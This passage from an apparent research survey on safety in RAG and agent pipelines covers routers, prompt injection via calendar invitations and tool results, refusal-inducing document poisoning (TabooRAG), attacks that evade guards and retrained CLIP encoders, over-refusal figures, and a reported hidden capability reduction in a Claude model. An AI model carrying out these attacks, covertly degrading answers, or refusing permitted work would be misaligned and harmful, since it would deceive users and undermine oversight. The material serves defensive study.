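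The router's small advantage over the fairly chosen model came almost entirely from choosing a better single model for all requests. The router estimated each model's risk as λ × (risk on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average risk). Suppose model A's risk is 10% on this request and 20% on average, while model B's is 30% and 15%. The router picks A if λ is 1, but if λ is 0 it picks B for every request. Tuning on the training data nearly always set λ to 0. The median difference between the router and the fairly chosen model was also zero.

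Routing did work when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data. The router beat even the model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points on average. It could learn which model was weak on which category. This may be useful for a support desk whose requests rarely change, but it is less useful against attackers, who can look for a category the router hasn't seen.

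The copyright category contributed a large part of the hindsight error in these results, and removing it cut the difference between unfamiliar and familiar categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. Always using the safest model also has a drawback, since the lowest-harm model among the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

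### Harm that arrives after the decision

Suppose the employee's request to book Friday off goes to a model router, which finds nothing wrong and picks a cheap model. The agent then opens her calendar, where an invitation from a stranger contains an instruction to send him her files. The router could not have checked that instruction, because it picked the model before the agent read the invitation.

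Bhatti and Vaddina estimated how much a router could achieve in such cases, using published runs of AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain planted instructions. Even a router that always picked the best model for each task before the agent started would have reduced harm by at most about two percentage points compared with one fixed model. This is partly because one of the models had a harm rate of only 0.2%, which left little to gain. The test therefore can't show what routing would do for a set of models with different weaknesses. For GPT-4o, a vulnerable model, the strongest defense inside the agent reduced the harm rate on one type of attack from 47.7% to 6.8%.

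A system could also route again after each tool result, when it would have the missing information, but it would need a reliable sign of trouble. One possible sign is the acting model's own comment that a text looks suspicious. In another set of published runs, GPT-5.4 made such a comment in 22.6% of runs, but in only 3.0% when the attacker knew which model was in use and chose the attack text accordingly.

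The researchers then simulated a system that hands the task to a second model whenever the first makes no such comment. Suppressing the comments led to more handovers. This reduced harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points when the possible replacements included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted nearly all the attacks, and increased it by 2.3 to 8.9 points when they did not include it. These figures come from recombining old runs. Bhatti and Vaddina found no study that had switched models during a live attack.

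### What a router knows when it decides

Whether a router should make a particular decision depends on whether the necessary information exists at that point and reaches the router.

| Decision | What it depends on | Does the router have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a tool from someone who may not use it | The user's identity and the operator's rules | Yes, if the system supplies them |
| Send an openly dangerous request to a better-protected model | The wording of the request | Often, but with false alarms |
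| Recognize that a user is in distress | Often earlier messages or conversations | Only if it receives them |
| Tell a security tester from an intruder | Identity and authorization | Not from the request alone |
| Judge whether a tool does what its description promises | The tool's maker, code and behavior | Not from the description |
| Judge whether a particular action is safe | The details of the action and the tool results so far | No, they don't exist yet |

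A tool router can do the most good with the first of these decisions, by offering only the tools the task requires. For the employee's request, it could offer only a tool that adds entries to her own calendar. If the stranger's invitation then told the agent to email her files, the agent would have no email tool, even if the router had not recognized the attack. The software that runs the tools must enforce this limit, because a model could ignore a recommendation.

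Some tasks will fail because they turn out to need a tool the router withheld. A planted instruction could still make the agent misuse the calendar tool, for example by booking off the whole month. Preventing that requires a policy that checks each action when the agent attempts it, after routing.

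## Can an embedding model be trained to behave safely?

Training can make an embedding model safer, at least for images. Retrained models return far fewer unsafe pictures for unsafe queries, and a retrained text encoder can stop an image generator from producing most of the nudity that attackers try to elicit. But the training usually makes the model worse at other tasks, and there appears to be no published text retriever trained this way.

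The main obstacle is that an embedding model has to return a vector for every input, so training can't teach it to decline one. Training can only change an input's position in the embedding space, and developers have to decide where harmful inputs should go.

### Redirecting unsafe inputs

Most of this work builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for text and another for images. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space, where a caption's vector lies close to those of matching images, so a text query can find images.

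In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) trained both encoders to treat an unsafe input like a harmless one about a similar scene. This required examples in sets of four: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. They took the safe images and captions from an existing collection of captioned photographs. To create the unsafe versions, they trained Llama 2 on 100 example pairs to add violence, nudity, drug use and other unsafe content to captions, then used an image generator to illustrate the rewritten captions. The resulting dataset, ViSU, contains 165,000 sets.

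The training has two goals. Let E be the encoder in training, E₀ a frozen copy of the original, x a safe input and x* its unsafe version. In their simplest form, the two losses are:

- Redirection: −cos(E(x*), E₀(x)), which falls as the unsafe input moves toward the original position of the safe one.
- Preservation: −cos(E(x), E₀(x)), which is lowest when the safe input stays where it was.

Suppose the original model puts a safe caption at (1, 0) and its unsafe version at (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the redirection loss starts at −0.6. If training moves the unsafe caption to (0.8, 0.6), the loss falls to −0.8, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when the unsafe caption is also at (1, 0). Without the preservation loss, safe captions would move too, and ordinary search results would get worse. Each loss also has a contrastive counterpart that compares captions with images.

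In a test collection of safe and unsafe images, the safety-trained CLIP ranked the matching safe image first for 8.0% of unsafe captions, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP. It ranked the matching image in the top 20 for 58.0% of captions, up from 33.2%. The remaining results weren't necessarily harmful, because any other safe image also counted as a miss.

A second test measured harm more directly. It mixed real unsafe images from three sources with 10,000 ordinary ones and recorded how often an unsafe caption returned an unsafe image as the top result. For the two sources of nude and pornographic images, the rate fell from 57.1% to 8.4% and from 55.2% to 9.8%. For the third, which covers subjects such as harm and discrimination, it fell from 47.8% to 16.7%. Filtering the training data was much less effective, as a CLIP model trained on filtered web data still returned unsafe images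 50% to 64% of the time.

Searches in the other direction, from an unsafe image to a text, improved less. The paper reports that unsafe results fell by more than 30 percentage points for all three sources, but its figures for the third show a drop of only about 7 points, from 41.4% to 34.5%.

Redirection could also make harmless queries retrieve unsafe images. The image encoder processes the stored images as well as the queries, so an unsafe image may end up with nearly the same vector as a harmless one. The tests by Poppi and colleagues don't cover this risk, because the collection they searched with harmless captions held only harmless images.

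### Choosing a closer destination

Moving so many vectors makes the model worse at other tasks. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with zero-shot classification, in which the model, without training for the task, gives an image the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 74.3% for CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP.

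Yousaf and colleagues attribute the problem to the safe captions that training moves unsafe inputs toward. Each unsafe caption in ViSU is paired with one fixed safe caption, and some of the pairs match badly. For example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with one about a cake next to some fruit. The contrastive part of the training also pushes the unsafe input away from other safe captions in the same batch, even when one of them would be a better match.

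SafeR-CLIP instead compares each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the training data and uses the closest one as the target, so the vector doesn't have to move as far. For an unsafe image, one of the losses is log(1 + e^(u − s)), where u is the image's cosine similarity with its unsafe caption and s is its cosine similarity with the chosen safe caption. If u is 0.3 and s is 0.1, the loss is about 0.80. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to about 0.60. Being close to other safe captions doesn't increase the image's loss. Training starts with pairs that are already similar and adds harder ones later.

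The table compares four models that Yousaf and colleagues tested under the same conditions. NSFWCaps is their own test set, and the fourth and fifth columns show results on real unsafe images. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe caption finds its safe image first, ViSU | Same, NSFWCaps | Unsafe caption returns an unsafe image, nudity | Same, harm and discrimination | Zero-shot accuracy |
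|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.8 | 3.8 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 74.3 |
| CLIP, further trained on safe pairs only | 2.0 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 67.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 14.5 | 35.4 | 43.1 | 26.6 | 52.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.9 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 16.9 | 60.2 |

SafeR-CLIP recovered 8.0 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP had lost. Further training on safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, so redirection accounts for only part of each model's loss, about 15 points for Safe-CLIP and about 7 for SafeR-CLIP.

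The jump on NSFWCaps is less impressive than it looks. The set has 1,000 groups of two images and two captions, many showing objects that are rare in the training data, so it is a useful test of unfamiliar material. But Yousaf and colleagues kept only the groups whose safe and unsafe captions were most alike, which removes bad matches and also favors a method that sends each input to its nearest safe neighbor.

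Real unsafe images are a harder test, and SafeR-CLIP still returned one for more than a quarter of the captions about nudity. The original CLIP returned one almost every time in the same test, but only 57.1% of the time in the Safe-CLIP study, which used images from the same source. These rates evidently depend on how researchers set up the search, so they can only be meaningfully compared within one study.

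*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with Safe-CLIP, which treats every generated caption and image in its training data as unsafe. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In a new dataset of 195,000 sets, the caption, the image or both were harmless in 47.7% of the generated pairs. The ShieldCLIP method labels captions and images separately and redirects only the unsafe ones. Automatic classifiers assign the labels, and human reviewers agreed with 86% of them for text and 81% for images, so many errors probably remain.

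### The text encoder in an image generator

Redirection suits image generation better than it suits search. In a typical image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion module generates an image from them. If the encoder leaves out the harmful part of the prompt, the diffusion module generates something else. Most earlier safeguards changed the diffusion module.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two places. Its method, AdvUnlearn, repeatedly searches for a small change to the prompt that brings nudity back, then trains the model to resist it. A second term in the loss keeps the model's behavior on 243 harmless prompts close to the original. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely studied open generator, under an attack that AdvUnlearn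 had not used in training. ESD is an older method without this adversarial step. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Diffusion module | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Diffusion module | 64.79 | 19.88 |
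| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

AdvUnlearn worked far better when applied to the text encoder, with about the same loss of image quality. ESD blocked even more attacks there but ruined the images, so modifying the encoder is effective but can easily damage it.

A retrained encoder can also replace the original in other generators. It reduced attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion v1.5, a closely related model, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. An attack that inserts its own vectors instead of words succeeded 39.44% of the time against the protected v1.4 model. That attack requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open generator has. They could also put the original encoder back, so this safeguard makes most sense for a company that runs the generator as a service.

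*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) trains a text encoder to keep the vectors of safe prompts near their original positions and turn those of unsafe prompts to any direction at right angles to the originals (a cosine of 0). On Stable Diffusion v1.4, this removed at least 98% of the exposed body parts that a nudity detector had found, for ordinary unsafe prompts and for three kinds of attack. It also changed the images for safe prompts less than six other methods did.

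The direction of the vector mattered much more than its length. In a separate experiment, rotating the vectors of unsafe prompts removed 99.3% of the nudity, while a change of the same size that lengthened them removed 35.7%. This is encouraging for retrieval, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. But a search engine that rotated a query's vector without choosing a new direction for it could return documents about anything, including other harmful ones.

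*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which pairs explicit prompts with harmless versions and trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell their vectors apart. The encoder trains against the discriminator until the two groups of vectors look alike. The method is based on the inequality R(explicit) ≤ R(harmless) + d, where R is the probability that a group of prompts leads to an explicit image and d is the largest difference a classifier can find between the two groups of vectors. Suppose the best classifier flags 60% of the explicit prompts and 55% of the harmless ones, so d is 5 percentage points. If the harmless prompts lead to explicit images 1% of the time, the explicit ones can do so at most 6% of the time. This limit applies only to the kinds of prompts included in the comparison, and an attacker may find others.

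The training used 250 pairs and took five seconds. Across three sets of attack prompts, it cut the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%, compared with a rate of 56.0% under Safe-CLIP. On the newer v3.5, the rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%. Images for ordinary prompts matched their captions slightly less well than before. The comparison disadvantages Safe-CLIP, which covers 20 categories of unsafe content, because these tests covered only nudity. Farashah and colleagues leave open how well the method resists relearning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to restore the erased concept.

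For a wider range of harm, the best evidence comes from *ShieldCLIP*, by Poppi and colleagues, which tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on about 4,700 prompts covering hate, violence, self-harm and four other categories. ShieldCLIP, a retrained text encoder, reduced the share of harmful images from 38.1% to 3.5%, compared with 21.8% for Safe-CLIP, 16.8% for SafeR-CLIP and 3.9% for DES, another retrained text encoder. The two classifiers that judged these images had also labeled ShieldCLIP's training data, which may have lowered its measured rate, although the study also used other classifiers and human judges.

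Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the prompt's vectors while the image is forming, using a safety score for the expected final image, so the adjustment can respond to what the image will show even if the prompt sounds harmless.

### Why text search is harder

An unsafe caption describes the unsafe picture itself, so a model can often detect the problem without information about the user. In text search, the harm may depend on what the user does with the page. For example, a cleaner might ask which products give off toxic gas when mixed so that she can store them apart, while someone else types the same question because he wants to make the gas. Both need the same safety sheet, and the encoder gives both questions the same vector, so any training that diverts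 his search will also divert hers.

It is also unclear where the model should redirect such a question. A peaceful street scene may be an acceptable substitute for a violent one, but a page of general cleaning tips doesn't replace a warning about toxic gas. The cleaner might even conclude that her products are safe to mix, because redirection, unlike a refusal, gives her no sign that the system withheld something.

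In a RAG pipeline, redirection might still help with openly harmful requests. Off-topic pages had little effect on refusals in the tests by Nawal and colleagues, so if an encoder matched such a request with irrelevant documents, the generator might still refuse it visibly. No one appears to have published a test of this idea.

BehnamGhader and colleagues found that a language model's safety training transfers poorly to retrieval, so a safe text retriever would need its own safety training. Unlike Safe-CLIP, the closest existing approach, *LLM2Vec-Gen*, doesn't train on pairs of safe and unsafe texts. A good test of a retriever trained on such pairs would include harmful and legitimate queries that need the same page. Otherwise, a model that had become bad at finding anything about poisons or explosives would look safe.

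### Detecting harm instead of hiding it

An embedding model can also help another component decide whether to refuse. It then doesn't need to map harmful inputs to a particular place in the vector space, but their vectors must be distinguishable from those of harmless inputs.

Training a text encoder to redirect harmful prompts can remove some of the information a detector could use to recognize them, at least for sexual content. Farashah and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of the original encoder, and these could separate explicit prompts from their harmless versions at every layer. After TEA training, the separation was weaker at every layer, most of all in the last ones.

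*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) aims to get both detection and redirection from one model. Its version of CLIP uses hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the center and specific ones farther out. It treats an unsafe caption or image as a more specific version of a safe one, so unsafe content ends up farther from the center and distance can serve as a warning. The operator can move a suspicious query inward to get safer results, or leave it where it is if the user is, for example, a content moderator. However, Yousaf and colleagues point out that such spaces don't currently work with the systems developers have built on CLIP.

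Embeddings can also help detect harm that isn't apparent from any single request. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies users who split a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary embedding model may not connect these questions, because they concern different subjects.

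Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model to place questions close together when they serve the same plan. They used contrastive training, as for an ordinary retriever, but each positive pair is two questions from one plan instead of a query and a relevant document. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the most closely related past questions and gives the whole group to a guard model, which judges whether the questions together suggest a harmful aim.

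On reworded questions, the new model put 64.9% of the related questions in its top ten, compared with 58.8% for an embedding model more than 25 times its size. A guard based on Qwen3-8B recognized 52.1% of the questions that belonged to harmful plans when it had one past question as context, and 74.1% when it had five. With five, 8.7% of its alarms were false. The guard recognized 68.0% when it used the same small embedding model without the new training.

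The guard itself accounts for many of the remaining misses. Even when the researchers gave it five questions known to come from the same harmful plan, it detected the plan only 76.8% of the time. A larger guard, Qwen3-14B, raised fewer false alarms but detected only 58.5% of plans with the new retriever. False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in real traffic, where harmful plans are probably much rarer.

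When the researchers also hid the test questions among 50,000 real user queries, the new model's first result came from the right plan 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking questions from other plans for each test question. Harmful plans were the hardest to piece together. With all the distractors in place, the five retrievers tested put a question from the right plan first for 51% to 62% of harmful questions and 88% to 96% of benign ones.

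Past questions can supply some of the context that a single query lacks. If the cleaner had earlier asked about storage rules and ventilation, a guard might correctly classify her question about toxic gas as legitimate. But the provider would have to keep and search its users' past conversations, which raises privacy problems, and an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts. Liao and colleagues propose the method for monitoring and triage, not as a complete defense, and warn that it could block innocent users whose unrelated questions happen to look like a plan.

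## What does refusal in the middle of a pipeline cost?

The main problem with refusal in the middle of a pipeline is that it may go unnoticed. A user can tell when the generator refuses, but when a retriever, reranker or filter withholds a document, the omission may not be visible to her or to the generator. These components also have little context for deciding what to withhold, and attackers can exploit their refusals. Passing on a visible warning instead avoids much of this harm, but only if something later in the pipeline handles the warning well.

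### Missing or withheld?

Suppose a content filter drops a company's leave policy because one section covers leave after a suicide in the family. An employee who asks about carrying over vacation days may be told that no policy exists, or get a plausible general rule from the generator's training. Neither answer looks like an error, so she has no reason to complain, and the company doesn't learn that its filter made a mistake.

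Such errors can add up. Suppose that 5% of questions have no relevant file, and that the filter wrongly removes the only relevant file for 2% of the rest. The search then returns no relevant file for 6.9% of questions, and the filter causes more than a quarter of these failures.

Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard in June 2026 in its new model, Claude Fable 5. Classifiers detected requests on risky subjects. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 still answered requests about developing frontier language models, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic's documentation described this reduction as "not visible to the user", and the company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

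Researchers and developers objected within hours, including some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 as well.

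There is some justification for secrecy, because someone who sees every block can reword a request until it passes, and an attacker who plants documents could use the notices the same way. But the critics' objection still applies at a rate as low as 0.03%. Once users know that some answers are secretly made worse, anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject has to wonder whether it was deliberate.

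Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, describes how another model can answer when a request is blocked. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees which model answered. Developers using its Messages API get a blocked request by default, with a category giving the reason. They can then try another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback, which the response records. This pattern is useful in pipelines because the next component is often a program, which can act on a category code but can't detect that a list of search results is shorter than it should be.

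Switching models when a safeguard triggers makes a system harder to test, even if the switching is openly announced. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% without those safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A RAG developer has a similar problem if the retriever's filter drops documents without recording it, because either the filter or the generator could then have caused a bad answer.

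Permission filters are an exception. A notice that the system has withheld a file about layoffs would reveal to an employee that such a file exists. A permission filter therefore often has to hide the omission from the user, though it can still log the omission for administrators.

### People who need harmful text

Many people search for harmful text as part of their work. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) sorted harmful requests by the professions that might legitimately need the material. Clinicians and pharmacists may need information on dosages or self-harm, and chemists may need synthesis procedures. Security researchers study malware, lawyers and police study criminal methods, and auditors need to know how fraud works. The sorting was a scheme for labeling data, so it doesn't show how common such searches are.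 But a retriever that avoided harmful text would be useless for much of this work, and for content moderation.

An embedding model can't make exceptions for these users, and even a classifier that reads the whole request has trouble with material that has both good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Growing a dangerous pathogen can also be a step toward a vaccine.

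Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly helping people with everyday health and educational questions. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

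The company defended the broad block by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is the best reply to the complaint about missing context, because if the possible harm is severe enough, a safeguard can be worth having even when most of its alarms are false. That many false alarms would be harder to justify for shoplifting guides. Blocked Fable 5 users also still got an answer from another capable model, whereas a dropped document may have no substitute.

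Another reply is that the rest of the system can supply the missing context. Anthropic offers biologists trusted access, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions. A search system could similarly use one embedding model for everyone and filter the results differently for moderators and the public. If the safety policy were built into the embedding model, serving both groups would probably require two models, each with its own set of document vectors.

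### Turning caution into an attack

An attacker can also use a system's caution to make it refuse harmless questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack, TabooRAG, in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. For each question, it plants one document that makes the subject look too risky or restricted to discuss. The document contains no instruction to refuse, so filters that look for planted instructions tend to miss it.

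The attack requires no more access than PoisonedRAG does. Safety-trained models refuse for similar reasons, so a document developed on one model often triggers refusals in another. For example, documents developed on Llama-3-8B made GPT-5.2 decline 83.3% of the questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

The study covered nine generators and 200 questions from each of three datasets. After a guard classifier screened new documents for planted instructions, the attack made the generators decline an average of 62.1% of the questions they could otherwise answer, compared with 37.1% for the best competing attack in each test. These figures count any reply in which the generator said it couldn't answer and gave no real answer, so some may result from conflicting documents rather than safety training.

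Ordinary ranking didn't reliably keep the planted document out. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 on NQ, without the guard.

| Search setup | Planted document among the five retrieved (%) | Questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 82.4 | 76.3 |
| Embedding model and keywords | 95.4 | 84.3 |
| Embedding model, then BGE reranker | 85.2 | 77.8 |
| Embedding model, then Qwen3 reranker | 98.1 | 89.8 |
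| Embedding model and keywords, then BGE reranker | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| Embedding model and keywords, then Qwen3 reranker | 98.1 | 88.9 |

Adding the BGE reranker to the embedding model made little difference to the attack's success. The Qwen3 reranker, which is built on a language model, helped the attacker, much as the Qwen3-8B reranker did in the shopping test by Yin and colleagues.

A reranker with its own safety behavior, which judged each document separately and dropped those about risky subjects, might remove the planted document and stop the attack. But it would probably also drop genuine safety warnings and legal notices, which the planted documents resemble.

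A reranker that refused the whole request would make matters worse, because one planted document could then deprive the user of every candidate. Something similar happened by accident in Gruber's tests, where Google's content filter blocked some reranking requests because of words in the candidate passages. Apparently no one has published a test of whether an attacker could trigger such blocks on purpose. Still, a reranker that can refuse should do so one document at a time.

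### Over-refusal without an attacker

Harmful text can also cause needless refusals when nobody has planted it. Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025), in *COVER*, call this context-driven over-refusal, in which the supplied documents trigger the model's safeguards even though the question is harmless. They found that strict system prompts didn't necessarily lead to more of these refusals, and suggest that some models are more cautious when they have no explicit instructions.

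Maskey and colleagues measured how often models refused questions combined with three, five or seven texts, of which none, some or all were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model refused more often as the number of harmful texts rose, and it refused chemistry questions most often.

The Llama figure is probably far higher than it would be in an ordinary product, since most of the test prompts contained harmful text. The harmful texts also replaced useful ones, and the model had instructions to answer only from what it was given, so some refusals may have been due to missing information.

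The researchers then adjusted the models' internal states to resemble those for harmless questions the models had answered. This reduced the refusal rate to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. However, they chose the settings using part of the test set. Their main results also cover only harmless questions, so it isn't clear whether the adjusted models would still refuse harmful ones.

These results partly support filtering documents. If a harmless question brings up a harmful text that the answer doesn't need, removing the text could prevent a refusal. The filter would have to assess the question as well as the text, because a toxicologist's harmless question may need the passage that looks dangerous.

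### What it costs to change the policy

Safety policies change, and a policy trained into an embedding model is harder to change than one applied by a separate filter. Retraining the model generally changes its vectors. Query vectors from the new version can't be reliably compared with document vectors from the old one, so a company that updates the model has to re-embed its whole document collection.

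A collection of 10 million passages with 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) contains 5 billion tokens. Processing them at an assumed price of $0.15 per million tokens would cost $750. A billion passages of the same length would cost $75,000. At an assumed rate of a million tokens per minute, the smaller collection would take about three and a half days.

Storage adds to the cost. A Gemini Embedding 2 vector has 3,072 numbers and takes up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Ten million vectors take up about 123 gigabytes, and the company would need twice that during the changeover if it kept the old index running.

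At these prices, the objection is weaker than it seems, at least for a company with a few million passages. Testing may well cost more than the new vectors. A new embedding model can change the ranking for every query, including those unrelated to safety, so the company would have to recheck search quality. It would also have to reset any similarity thresholds and repeat its tests with planted documents.

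For its biology update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what a separate classifier should block, consulting experts, creating new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. A developer who changed the policy inside an embedding model would probably have to take similar steps and also recompute the vectors in every collection that uses the model.

A developer could avoid re-embedding the collection by retraining only the part of the model that processes queries. That might divert harmful queries, but it couldn't move harmful documents away from ordinary queries.

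### Dropping compared with flagging

When a component classifies a document as possibly harmful, it can drop the document or pass it on with a warning. The better choice depends on how well the next model or person in the pipeline can judge the document, and on whether dropping a harmless document does more damage than letting a harmful one through.

The guard that Yin and colleagues trained would catch about 95 of 100 altered documents and wrongly flag about 39 of 900 clean ones. The table uses these figures to roughly compare dropping all flagged documents with sending them to a reviewer, which could be a person or another model. The reviewer's accuracy is hypothetical and is the same for altered and clean documents.

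| What happens to flagged documents | Altered documents that get through | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 5 | 39 |
| Reviewed with 90% accuracy | 14.5 | 3.9 |
| Reviewed with 60% accuracy | 43 | 15.6 |

Flagging with the better reviewer keeps about 35 more clean documents than dropping does, but lets through 9.5 more altered ones. Flagging is therefore better unless an altered document does more than about 3.7 times as much damage as the loss of a clean one. With the weaker reviewer, that limit falls to about 0.6 times. In a shop, a manipulated product description may do little more harm than a missing product, so flagging could make sense with the better reviewer. If an altered document could make an agent send private files to a stranger, the system should drop suspect documents.

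A generator may not be good at reviewing flagged documents. Harmful documents make some generators answer questions they should refuse, and others refuse questions they should answer. A written warning in the prompt could increase needless refusals, since TabooRAG also triggers refusals by describing a risk. There appears to be no published test of this. Storing the flag in a separate field that a program reads may be safer, because the text of a document can't imitate it there. The program could then keep the flagged document from triggering any action, or show its source to the user.

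Too many flags are also a problem, because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong, and every additional check adds false alarms. Some documents should never reach a reviewer, such as a salary file that neither the user nor the reviewer is allowed to read.

When a system drops a document because of its content, it can at least report that it withheld something, without naming the document or the exact rule. The employee whose leave policy disappeared would then know to ask the personnel office. In a search tool without a generator, the user can decide whether to view flagged results. A moderator could open them directly, while a product for the general public could keep them hidden and show only the number.

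## Do several imperfect checks add up to a strong one?

Several imperfect checks can add up to a strong one, but only if they miss different attacks. In tests, they have often missed the same ones. One three-layer defense for RAG stopped nearly every attack until the attacker adapted to its first layer. After that, the defense worked no better than having none.

The usual advice is to layer several checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough to depend on alone. For RAG, *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards at every stage from the query to the answer. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The value of an added layer depends on how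 often the checks fail together.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a pipeline checks the query, the retrieved documents and the answer, and each check misses 20% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, a request that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the next. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of harmful requests get past all three.

Suppose that 10% of harmful requests get past all three checks for a shared reason, such as the same gap in their training data. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the other requests (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). All three together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%, which is more than 12 times the figure for independent checks. Testing each check separately would show a 20% miss rate in both cases. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring the total below 10%.

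False alarms also add up. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, then 94.1% of harmless requests (0.98³) pass all three and the pipeline blocks the other 5.9%. It would block fewer if the checks tended to flag the same requests.

The table applies these rates to a million queries a day, of which 100 are harmful. In the first three rows, a single alarm blocks a query.

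| Setup | Harmful queries missed, independent checks | Harmful queries missed, shared weakness | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 20 | 19,998 |
| Two checks | 4 | 11.1 | 39,596 |
| Three checks | 0.8 | 10.1 | 58,802 |
| Three checks, two alarms needed to block | 10.4 | 13.1 | 1,184 |

If the checks are independent, adding a third check stops about three more harmful queries a day and blocks about 19,200 more harmless ones, or 6,000 for each harmful query stopped. If the checks have the shared weakness, the third stops only one more harmful query a day and blocks just as many harmless ones.

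The last row, which requires two alarms to block a query, is a compromise that layered designs often overlook. It blocks far fewer harmless queries than a single check does and also misses fewer harmful ones. If the checks share a weakness, this rule misses only three more harmful queries a day than the strictest rule. However, each check must report its result to a component that counts the alarms, instead of blocking the query itself.

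*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the general formula for two checks. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two 20% miss rates and a ρ of 0.44, this gives 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11%, which matches the table's figure for two checks with a shared weakness. A positive correlation reduces the benefit of the second check, but that check still helps if it stops some attacks that the first misses.

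The formula assumes that both checks receive the same input. In a real pipeline they run in sequence, so an earlier check can change the input to a later one, which can make the later check more or less effective.

### How often real checks fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. The paper also describes a recent study of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

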